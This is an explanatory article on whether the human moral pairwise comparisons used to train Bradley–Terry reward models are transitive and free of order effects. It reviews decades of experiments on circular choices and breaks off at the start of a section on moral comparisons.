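# Intransitivity and Order Effects in the Human Moral Comparisons Used to Train Reward Models

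## What does a reward model assume about moral comparisons?

A reward model is a program that learns from human choices between pairs of options to give each option a single number. Developers show people two answers, actions or outcomes, ask which is better (a pairwise comparison), and fit the reward model to the replies. They then train another system to produce options with high numbers. AI companies use this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to shape how chatbots behave. Some of the comparisons concern right and wrong. A single number per option cannot represent two patterns that can occur in human choices. A person may prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which makes the preferences intransitive. Or the person's answer may depend on which option came first, which is an order effect.

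### From a click to a policy

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 paid online participants to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The eight patients covered every combination of two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health, and each participant judged all 28 possible pairs in random order. In one pair, both patients were 30. One had one alcoholic drink a month and had skin cancer in remission, while the other had five drinks a day before diagnosis and had no other major health problem. The survey required a choice for every pair and recorded each choice as a winner and a loser, producing 8,092 records in total.

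To get from records to numbers, researchers usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(u(x)-u(y)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

Here P(x over y) is the probability that a judge picks x, u(x) and u(y) are the two scores, e is the constant 2.718…, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Freedman and colleagues used an equivalent version with positive strengths, p = e^u, and set the most popular patient's strength to 1. The light drinker with cancer had a strength of 0.236, and the heavy drinker had a strength of 0.103. The model's probability that a judge picks the light drinker over the heavy drinker is therefore 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70%,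 which corresponds to a difference of 0.83 in u.

Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. In practice a computer minimises the log-loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(c_k)-u_\theta(r_k)\big)$$

N is the number of comparisons, and k indexes them. In comparison k, the judge chose option c_k and rejected option r_k. θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model, and u_θ is the scores they produce. At a gap of 0.83, a click for the light drinker adds 0.36 to the sum (minus the natural logarithm of 0.70), and a click for the heavy drinker adds 1.19. Each click moves the gap towards the option chosen, and moves it more when the model gave that option a lower probability.

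With eight patients, θ can be eight numbers, but a chatbot has too many possible replies to give each one its own number. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard solution, which is to take a language model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into one score.

The last step is to make decisions with the scores. In the kidney study, a matching algorithm found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the arrangement with the highest total strength among those that reached that number. In simulations, it matched the most favoured kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), notes that an algorithm using one pooled set of scores will always save the higher-scoring of two patients. If 70%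 of people would save one patient over the other, the algorithm still chooses that patient every time.

For a chatbot, the second system is itself a trained model, or policy, which gives every possible reply some probability. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the usual objective as maximising the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The best policy under that objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(u/β) and rescales. If two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.83, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.3 times as likely when β is 1, and about 4,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. The size of a gap can matter a great deal here, whereas Freedman and colleagues got almost the same transplants when they kept the order of their patients but spaced the weights evenly.

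According to Lambert, most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also treats them as typical. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift towards reward models that write a critique or apply a checklist before they judge. Raheja and Pochhi show that Bradley–Terry is also built into the loss of direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

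### What the formula implies

Swapping the two options changes the sign of u(x) − u(y). Since σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), the probabilities of choosing x and of choosing y sum to one, whichever appears first on the screen. This property is called antisymmetry. If two patients have equal scores but people pick the one they read first 60% of the time, then x wins 60% of the time when x comes first and y wins 60% of the time when y comes first, so the two figures sum to 120% instead of 100%. This tendency is called position bias, and the formula has no term for it. Freedman and colleagues reversed the screen order for half of their participants, which balances the bias across the group but leaves it in each person's answers.

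Transitivity also follows, because u assigns each option a single number. If u(x) is greater than u(y) and u(y) is greater than u(z), then u(x) is greater than u(z), so the model must predict that people will choose x over z more than half the time.

The model also fixes how often A must beat C, given how often A beats B and B beats C. Under the formula, the odds of x over y equal e^(u(x) − u(y)), so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 for each pair. The model then requires A to beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or about 84.5% of the time. People who choose A over C only 70% of the time don't fit the model, even though their choices contain no cycle. Freedman and colleagues work through a milder example, in which a hundred people prefer a to b 63 times, b to c 58 times and a to c 72 times. Multiplying the odds for the first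 two pairs gives about 70 for the last. The fitted scores give 64, 59 and 71, because the model has only two free score differences to match three proportions.

The loss is a sum over comparisons, so it treats each label as independent of who gave it and what that person had just read. Twenty-eight answers from one participant count the same as one answer from each of 28 people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions. The model can't represent a carry-over effect, in which an earlier case influences the judgment of a later one, even if each pair on its own appears to fit the model.

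The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from different assumptions about where the randomness in comparisons comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each reply has a fixed true score, that each annotator adds a private bias to it, and that the annotator then picks the reply with the higher total. This gives Bradley–Terry if the differences between biases follow a logistic curve, and an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone if they follow a normal curve. The choice of curve matters little in the example above, where Thurstone's model gives 85.3% instead of 84.5%. But one can also derive Bradley–Terry by assuming that the comparison itself is random. A fitted 70% may therefore describe one person whose answers are noisy, or a crowd in which seven people in ten are certain that x is better and three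 are certain that y is.

An apparent cycle in one person's answers can come from noise or from a real cycle in that person's preferences. To tell which, researchers need to repeat the questions to the same person and run a statistical test. Pooling answers from several people can also produce a cycle, even if each person's ranking is consistent. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

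### The general form and its special case

All this is easier to keep straight with a second piece of notation. Let v(x,y) be the strength of preference for x over y, measured as the logarithm of the odds: positive if x wins more often, zero for an even split. Antisymmetry is then the equation

$$v(x,y) = -v(y,x)$$

and a single score per option is the special case

$$v(x,y) = u(x) - u(y).$$

Position bias violates the first equation, and cycles violate the second, even when the first holds. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, whichever option is shown first. Every strength is then 0.85 one way and −0.85 the other, which is antisymmetric, but no three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A single score for each option exists exactly when v(x,y) + v(y,z) + v(z,x) = 0 for every three options. The scores are then u(x) = v(x,o), where o is any option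 chosen as the zero point.

Antisymmetry here means that v(x,y) = −v(y,x), which permits ties between different options. This sense of the word comes from matrices. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) defines an antisymmetric matrix as one that sums to zero with its transpose, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls the same property skew-symmetry. In the theory of order relations, by contrast, a relation such as "at most as large as" is antisymmetric if it can hold in both directions only between a thing and itself, which rules out such ties.

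*Re-evaluating Evaluation* also proves that any antisymmetric table of strengths splits into a transitive part, with one rating per option, and a cyclic part that works like rock-paper-scissors. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) extends this theorem from finite tables to functions. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, an option's score is its average strength against all options, and the cyclic part is what remains of each strength after subtracting the difference in scores. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all at 70%, the scores are 0.56, 0 and −0.56. The cyclic part is then a strength of 0.28 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. A table can therefore have a cyclic part even when all its majorities are consistent with a single ranking, so finding a cyclic part is weaker evidence of intransitivity than finding an actual cycle.

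The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the idea that a single utility function can represent human preferences to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires preferences to be complete, transitive and meet two further conditions. The lecture adds that RLHF satisfies essentially none of these conditions, since preferences drift, depend on framing and involve several dimensions at once. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person as holding several priorities, and prove that Bradley–Terry and related models cover only the case where all the evidence from those priorities reduces to one difference in score. These models treat indecision as noise, so someone torn between saving a thousand strangers and saving their own mother looks the same in the data as someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag.

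### Moral judgments on a scale

Researchers were scaling moral judgments this way long before anyone trained a reward model. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and had them underline the more serious offence in each pair. Students who found two offences equally serious had to guess. From the proportion of students who chose each offence in each pair, he computed one seriousness value per offence. These values reproduced the votes rather well. For example, they predicted that 83% of students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Most errors were small, though occasionally one reached 8 or 9 percentage points.

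When the students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% rated homicide worse, but the finished scale, which draws on the comparisons with all the other offences, ranked rape as worse. Thurstone thought the data might be unreliable. If opinion were evenly split, a sample of 266 students would produce a margin that wide about one time in twenty, so his explanation is possible but not secure. He also conceded that his theory described one person judging the same pair repeatedly, whereas his data came from many people each judging it once. The data could not have revealed position bias either, because each pair appeared only once on the list. His table shows 75.4% for forgery over bootlegging and 24.6% for the reverse, but the second figure is just 100 minus the first.

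Survey researchers now use Bradley–Terry in much the same way. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed 3,973 people in the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Each person judged about six pairs drawn from 74 descriptions and could also answer that the two were about the same. A Bradley–Terry model that allowed for ties gave each violation one severity score. The American data contained 14,063 answers for 2,701 possible pairs, or about five per pair, so the scores depended mostly on indirect comparisons. Severity rankings correlated strongly even between the political extremes. That is reassuring about pooling different people's answers, but group averages can agree even when individuals'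 judgments contain cycles.

Freedman and colleagues used such scores to make decisions, and Flanigan and Si list similar projects on driving dilemmas and deliveries to food banks. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used the method to train a driving policy. Annotators saw pairs of vehicle trajectories in which a collision was imminent and marked the "more ethically appropriate" one. A Bradley–Terry model learned from their choices, and the policy learned from that model. The policy followed a rule of minimising casualties in 42.5% of the test scenarios. In about half of all cases it instead sacrificed the car's own occupants, which the annotators had tended to reward. There were only two annotators, so the result reflects their preferences rather than the public's.

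### How much of the training data is moral?

General chat-preference data include both moral and non-moral judgments, but most are non-moral. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 items from hh-rlhf, a public collection of chat comparisons from Anthropic, by the main value each expressed. Information seeking accounted for 37% and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, compared with 3% for justice and the rights of humans and animals. The labels describe the conversations, not the annotators' reasons for choosing, so they are only a rough guide to how often annotators chose on moral grounds.

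Dedicated moral datasets are a small part of reward-model training. The kidney survey has 8,092 choices, about a twentieth as many as the roughly 161,000 training rows in hh-rlhf, and they cover only 28 distinct pairs. Some well-known moral datasets are used later, for testing. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) turns two of them, ETHICS and Moral Stories, into pairs to test trained reward models.

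Chat data are also very sparse. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset compares each reply with only one other reply, once. Nobody compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, or sees the same pair again in the opposite order, so neither a cycle nor a position bias can appear as a contradiction between labels. Measuring how common these are among labelers requires experiments that show the same people the same options more than once.

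## How is intransitive choice detected, and how common is it?

People with a consistent ranking still produce cycles, because they make mistakes. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C but gives the wrong answer to one question in ten. They will get only the A against C comparison wrong 8.1% of the time, which produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. They will get only the other two comparisons wrong another 0.9% of the time, which produces the reverse cycle. With one wrong answer in five, the total rises from 9% to 16%. Someone who answers at random produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. A cycle in someone's answers is therefore weak evidence of a cycle in their preferences until researchers know how often the person makes mistakes.

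### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed taking every set of three options that a person has compared and counting the circular ones, or circular triads. A triple is consistent exactly when one of its options beats the other two. So if option i wins a_i of its comparisons, the number of circular triads among n options is

$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{a_i}{2}$$

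The first term is the number of triples, and the sum counts the consistent ones. For example, the eight patients in the kidney survey form 56 triples. A participant with a strict ranking who made no mistakes would have no circular triads, one answering at random would average 14, and the maximum is 20.

A count well below 14 suggests that the participant wasn't guessing, but it doesn't show whether the remaining cycles are slips. It is also a poor measure of how far someone is from having a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who, with one exception, always prefers the higher-numbered of two shapes from a set numbered 0 to 101. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one circular triad and preferring 0 to 101 would create a hundred, although in both cases changing a single answer would give a perfect ranking.

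### Tests on choice rates

To separate noise from preference, researchers ask the same person the same question many times. Let p(x,y) be the share of occasions on which the person picks x over y. Weak stochastic transitivity applies the ordinary definition to majorities, so if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, p(x,z) must be too. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) call this the weak utility model in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(x,z) to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two rates, and strong stochastic transitivity at least as large as the larger. Suppose someone picks x over y 80% of the time and y over z 60% of the time. The weak version then requires them to pick x over z at least 50% of the time, the moderate version at least 60%, and the strong version at least 80%. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter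 still because it fixes the rate at about 86%.

Weak stochastic transitivity makes sense for a person who has one ranking and gets each pair right more often than not. It makes less sense if the ranking changes. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a dissertation advisor who always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and her rankings of the three places on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over a term, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A two-thirds of the time each, even though her ranking on any given day is transitive. Pooling the votes of three people with these rankings would produce the same majority cycle.

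A random utility model allows for this by treating each choice as a draw from a mixture of rankings:

$$p(x,y) = \sum_{\text{rankings with } x \text{ above } y} P(\text{ranking})$$

The mixture can give the rankings any probabilities at all, but it still restricts the choice rates. A ranking that places x above y and y above z must place x above z, which leads to the triangle inequality:

$$p(x,y) + p(y,z) - p(x,z) \le 1$$

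For any single ranking, the left side is 0 or 1, so its average over rankings cannot exceed 1. Regenwetter and colleagues note that with up to five options, when people must pick one of each pair, choice rates that satisfy every triangle inequality always fit some mixture of rankings. With six or more options, the rates must also meet further conditions.

The two kinds of test can disagree in both directions:

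| p(x,y) | p(y,z) | p(x,z) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | holds | does not fit |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | holds | does not fit |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | fails | does not fit |

In the first row, the majorities form a cycle, but the triangle inequality holds because its left side is 0.8. One mixture that produces these rates uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often for 80% of choices, and their reverses equally often for the rest. No mixture can produce the second row. The person always picks x over y and y over z, so every ranking in the mixture would have to place x above z, but the person picks z over x half the time. The third row comes from an example in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) of a person with the fixed ranking xyz who errs 5% of the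 time on the first two pairs and 25% of the time on the third. This person's preferences are transitive, but the errors make the choices fail the triangle inequality.

So failing one of these tests doesn't prove that anyone has intransitive preferences, nor does passing prove that nobody does. A person who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but follows those preferences only 60% of the time, produces exactly the rates in the first row. If someone follows such a cycle equally often on each pair, their choices violate the triangle inequality only when that rate is above two thirds.

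### Tversky's experiments and the replies

Most of the argument about real cycles goes back to Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He built five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences and choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

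Tversky screened eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time in every pair of neighbouring gambles, but chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. Another described almost exactly the rule Tversky had predicted. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

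In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He selected 15 of 36 undergraduates and built new profiles for each student, based on their apparent threshold for noticing a difference in ability. Of the triples they judged, 30.7% violated weak stochastic transitivity, whereas the best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%. Each pair was repeated only three times, so the results are weak evidence about any one student, but they show that the pattern isn't confined to gambling.

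The psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's gambling data in 1985. Tversky had compared his test statistic with a standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong for a hypothesis made of inequalities. When someone's answers fall outside the region that transitivity permits, the best-fitting transitive rates lie on its edge, and the statistic follows a different distribution that depends on the edge's shape. With the right distribution, only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian model comparison and supported Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out mixtures of rankings.

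Forced choice can also make preferences look intransitive when they aren't. Tversky's participants couldn't say that two gambles were equally good, so someone with no preference had to pick one anyway. Choice rates near one half easily form majority cycles by chance, and the same can happen in a survey without a "no preference" option.

People often choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. In 1989 and 1991, the economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden argued that this could reflect a real cycle in preferences, in which people prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to a sum of money, and the same sum of money to the safer bet. They attributed the cycle to regret and, as evidence, showed that cycles in the direction they predicted outnumbered cycles in the other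 direction.

An imbalance of this kind is suggestive, but random errors can produce one too. A person with the ranking ABC who gets one question in five wrong produces one cycle 12.8% of the time and its reverse only 3.2% of the time. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiment in 1993 and found that a model of transitive preferences with random errors could account for the choices. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the model needed some error rates above 25%, which is high for a theory meant to explain people's choices. In 1998, Starmer and Sugden found the same imbalance, but some of their cycles didn't fit regret theory.

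Regenwetter and colleagues tested for intransitive choice using the triangle inequality and the correct statistical distributions. They began with 107 data sets from earlier studies that pooled answers from many people. Twelve fell outside the range that a mixture of rankings allows, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. As with the YouGov survey, pooled answers are weak evidence about individuals. In Tversky's data, six of the eight students fell outside the range, only one of them significantly.

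They also ran a version of Tversky's experiment with 18 students they hadn't preselected. Each student judged three sets of five gambles: Tversky's own at 2007 prices, a second cash set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student saw every pair 20 times and made 818 choices, including distractors. Only one student violated the mixture model significantly, and only on the two cash sets. That student had 29 circular triads out of 200 in the first set. Twelve of the data sets that didn't significantly violate the model had more than 29, and six of those twelve fitted it perfectly. One of the six had 49 circular triads, about as many as coin-tossing would produce.

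These results make it hard to claim that most people have strong, stable cycles in their preferences. But a mixture of rankings can fit a wide range of choice patterns. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect, on average, 77% of violations for choice rates drawn at random from outside the range the model permits. Real cycles with a fair amount of noise can produce rates inside that range, where the test would never detect them. The researchers acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data.

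### Repeating the whole pattern

Another objection, from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, is that tests on choice rates treat each answer as an independent draw, as if the person picked a fresh ranking for every question. If people instead keep one ranking for a whole session and change it later, their answers within a session are linked, which the separate rates for each pair don't show. Birnbaum's "true and error" model uses the whole pattern of answers. Researchers ask each question twice in the same session and assume that the person's true preferences stay fixed during it, so they count any reversal as an error. The model uses these reversals to estimate an error rate for each pair and how many people truly hold each of the eight possible preference patterns.

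Repeating the comparisons helps distinguish real cycles from errors, because errors rarely produce the same cycle twice. A transitive person who errs on 10% of comparisons shows a cycle 9% of the time, but shows the same cycle in both rounds only 0.7% of the time. A person with a real cycle and the same error rate shows it in both rounds 53% of the time.

*Risky decision making* (Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, 2016) applied this model to gambles in which people make a well-known mistake. The best gamble pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 otherwise. The worst pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 otherwise. For any amount, the best gamble gives at least as high a chance of winning that much or more, but in an earlier experiment about 70% of undergraduates chose the worst. If people chose the better option in each pair when they compared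 these gambles with a simpler one in between, but chose the worst gamble when they compared the two directly, they would have a real cycle. Birnbaum and colleagues found very few such people, if any. Participants also made the mistake less often as the experiment went on, so their answers weren't independent draws from a fixed mixture.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, argue that researchers had been using the wrong lotteries. They started from a mathematical example with three investments. A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A is more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A (with probability 5/9), so a fund manager who gets a bonus for picking the winner of each pair should choose intransitively. Butler and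 Pogrebna turned this idea into 11 triples of lotteries and gave them to 100 students at the University of Warwick, asking every question twice.

The share of students with a cycle ranged from 4% to 60%, depending on the triple and the round. The highest rates came from a triple with these lotteries, each outcome having a one-in-three chance:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

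On this triple, 59% of students gave circular answers the first time and 60% the second time, and 26% gave the same cycle twice. Errors around a single ranking produce cycles at most 25% of the time, unless the pair furthest apart in the ranking is also the most error-prone. A person who redraws one of three rankings for every question, like the advisor, completes the expected cycle 8 times in 27, or about 30%. The only simple kind of noise that comes close is an odd one, in which someone picks at random on the pair furthest apart but never errs on the other two, and so gives circular answers half the time.

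The other triples are less striking. Averaged over all 11, about a quarter of the first-round answers were circular, which is no more than random answering would give. But 11% of students repeated the same cycle, compared with 3% under random answering, so some of the cycles don't seem to be due to chance.

Birnbaum reanalysed the experiment in 2020 with his own model. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, he still found significant violations of transitivity, but they didn't match Butler and Pogrebna's explanation. In the lotteries above, X is likely to beat Y, Y to beat Z, and Z to beat X, but the most common pattern among the students was the reverse: Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Butler and Pogrebna had warned that their lotteries might also trigger this reverse cycle, which economists associate with the mismatch between choices and prices.

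### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a second kind of evidence, the time people take to choose. Decades of experiments show that people answer hard questions more slowly and less reliably than easy ones. If cycles were only noise, at least one choice in each cycle should tend to be slow, and fast choices alone should rarely form a cycle.

Their full method works separately for each person:

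1. For every pair, record what the person chose and how long each choice took, over many repetitions.
2. Pick a deadline, and compare how often the person chose x before the deadline with how often they chose y before it.
3. Repeat this for every possible deadline. If x is ahead or level throughout, and strictly ahead at some point, the data reveal a preference for x over y. If the lead changes hands, the pair is undecided.
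4. Look for cycles in which the data reveal a preference on every pair.

The reason this works is fairly simple. Let S be the strength of the person's preference for x over y at the moment of choosing, which varies around a true strength v(x,y). The method assumes that the noise averages out to zero and that stronger momentary preferences produce faster choices. Choosing x before a given deadline then means that S was above some level s, and choosing y before it means that S was below −s. The average of S is

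$$v(x,y) = \int_0^\infty \big[\Pr(S > s) - \Pr(S < -s)\big]\,ds$$

If x is ahead at every deadline, the bracket is never negative, so v(x,y) can't be negative either. The shape of the noise doesn't matter. Changing rankings don't matter either, provided that each ranking comes from a set of scores, because the average of the score differences is the difference between the average scores, and average scores can't form a cycle.

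The method doesn't confirm a preference just because a participant chose one option more often than the other. One participant in an earlier experiment preferred one lottery to a second 55% of the time, the second to a third 80% of the time, and the third to the first 60% of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, but for the last pair, which lottery was chosen more often depended on the deadline, so the method didn't confirm a preference. Another participant had a cycle with rates of 65%, 90% and 60%, and the method confirmed all three preferences.

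Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets. Davis-Stober and colleagues collected the first in 2015, from 60 people who each made 960 choices between lotteries. Kalenscher and colleagues collected the second in 2010, from 30 people who each made 200 choices in a brain scanner.

| Average per participant | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles | 95 | 306 |
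| Cycles violating weak stochastic transitivity | 19.5 (21%) | 47.2 (15%) |
| Share of those violations made up only of fast choices | 54% | 90% |
| Share of those violations that the full method confirms | 19% | 40% |

The fast-choice figures come from a rough first check that counts a choice as fast if it is quicker than the person's median. The last row gives the most important result, that roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the first data set and 6% in the second are confirmed as real. These are minimum figures if the method makes no false confirmations, since an undecided cycle may also be real. Among cycles in which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues could determine every preference, 19% were intransitive in the first data set and 14% in the second.

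The researchers call this conclusive evidence of intransitive preferences, which seems too strong. The proof applies to a person's true choice rates and response times, but they estimated these from as few as 20 answers per pair, and their check leaves no margin for sampling error. If someone with no preference chooses by tossing a coin 20 times, there is about a 35% chance that one option never falls behind. The method reached a verdict on 77% of pairs in the Kalenscher data, so chance could explain some of the verdicts but not most. The 306 possible cycles also reuse the same ten pairs, so one false verdict can create several false cycles, as with circular triads.

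### What makes people choose in circles?

Tversky explained intransitive choice by proposing that people compare options one dimension at a time. Under a lexicographic semiorder, a person looks first at the most important dimension and chooses by it if the difference is large enough. Otherwise they move on to the next dimension. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, works through an example with Tversky's gambles, which run from a (largest prize) to e (best odds). In the example, a person looks at the odds first and ignores differences below 3.5/24, then looks at the prizes and ignores differences below 35 cents. Only a and e differ enough in odds for the person to choose by them, so e beats a. The person chooses between a and c, and between c and e, by prize, so a beats c and c beats e, which completes a cycle.

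The similarity heuristic also ignores small differences but considers both dimensions together. If two options look alike on one dimension, the person decides by the other. With the same thresholds, a still beats c and c still beats e. But a and e differ noticeably on both dimensions, in opposite directions, so the rule as Guo tests it leaves the person indifferent between them. This is still intransitive, but whether forced choices show a cycle depends on how the person breaks the tie.

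In the cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues most often confirmed, people seem to accept small trade-offs one at a time but reject them in combination. In the Kalenscher data, some people accepted slightly worse odds for a slightly larger prize three times in a row, then gave up the whole gain in prize money to get the original odds back. In the Davis-Stober data, the most common cycle ran the other way. People twice gave up a little money for better odds, then gave up the whole improvement in odds to get the money back. A lexicographic semiorder can produce either pattern, depending on whether the person looks at the odds or the money first.

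Cycles don't require anyone to ignore information. In what Tversky called the additive difference model, a person compares two options on every dimension, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results:

$$v(x,y) = \sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big)$$

Here x_i is the value of option x on dimension i, u_i measures how good that value is, and φ_i determines how much a difference counts. Reversing the sign of a difference reverses the sign of its contribution, so v is antisymmetric. Tversky proved that with three or more dimensions, the model guarantees transitivity only if every φ_i is a straight line, so doubling a difference doubles its contribution. The sum is then a difference between two scores. With two dimensions, the φ functions may be curved, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of units.

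Regret and choosing the probable winner both bend the line, in opposite ways. Consider three bets whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely events occurs:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Y | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Z | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each bet offers the same chances of the same prizes, so anyone who judges the bets one at a time should be indifferent between them. According to regret theory, people also care about what they would have won with the other bet, and large regrets count more than proportionally. Choosing X over Y means missing out on $10 in two events, while choosing Y over X means missing out on $20 in one. If regret grows with the square of the amount missed, choosing Y brings more regret (400 against 200), so the person prefers X to Y. For the same reason, they prefer Y to Z and Z to X, which completes a cycle. Someone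 who only wants to end up with the better-paying bet ignores the size of the differences and has the opposite cycle of preferences. They prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, because in each pair the preferred bet pays more in two events out of three.

Choices alone often can't show which rule a person is following. Guo tested versions of the lexicographic semiorder and the similarity heuristic alongside transitive models on data from three experiments. Most of the models fit the choices fairly well, and the best one varied across people and sets of gambles. There was little evidence against transitivity.

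### How common are real cycles?

Estimates vary widely even for the same people. For the 30 participants in the Kalenscher data, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite one reanalysis in which a model that allows intransitivity best described seven people, and another in which such a model fit 14 well. The two figures measure different things, since a model can fit well without being the best. In a separate 2023 analysis, Birnbaum found that 7 of 22 people showed intransitive preferences at least some of the time. Other estimates are lower. Regenwetter and colleagues reported one intransitive student in 18, and Birnbaum and colleagues reported "very few, if any" intransitive people. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a similar split among replications of Tversky's lottery task, with early ones supporting him and later ones casting doubt.

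It seems likely that some people have real cycles in their preferences over simple lotteries, and that even these people rank most options consistently. These studies don't give a figure for the general population, because most of the samples are small and nearly all of the researchers chose lotteries they expected to produce cycles. Tversky wrote that he was asking only whether he could reliably produce exceptions to transitivity, not whether human preferences are transitive in general.

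How often people make circular choices depends heavily on the lotteries they are offered. Tversky gave 36 new students three versions of his gambles. Thirteen met his criterion for circular choice with the original gambles, six when he doubled the gaps between the odds, and eight when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes. In the Davis-Stober data, the ten most frequent confirmed cycles all came from the group of lotteries that differed by steps of $1.27, rather than the group that differed by steps of $3.13 to $4.96. Butler and Pogrebna included one ordinary triple as a control, and 8% of students gave circular answers to it in the first round and 4% in the second, compared with about 60% for the triple that produced them most often.

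The frequency of cycles may also depend on what people are choosing between. The review by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues lists reports of frequent cycles in choices between sound systems, flight plans and software packages, and between sums of money at different dates. The evidence is weaker for choices between hypothetical medical treatments and between potential sexual partners.

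## Are people's moral comparisons transitive?

Three experiments have tested directly whether people's moral choices follow a consistent ranking. In one, the choices of all 28 participants fitted transitive models. In another, most of 1,745 people answered 21 versions of a wartime dilemma without contradicting themselves once. In the third, two people in five made circular choices about which patients to treat. Differences in the kinds of options and the standards of proof seem to explain most of the disagreement between these results.

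### Choosing between kinds of wrong

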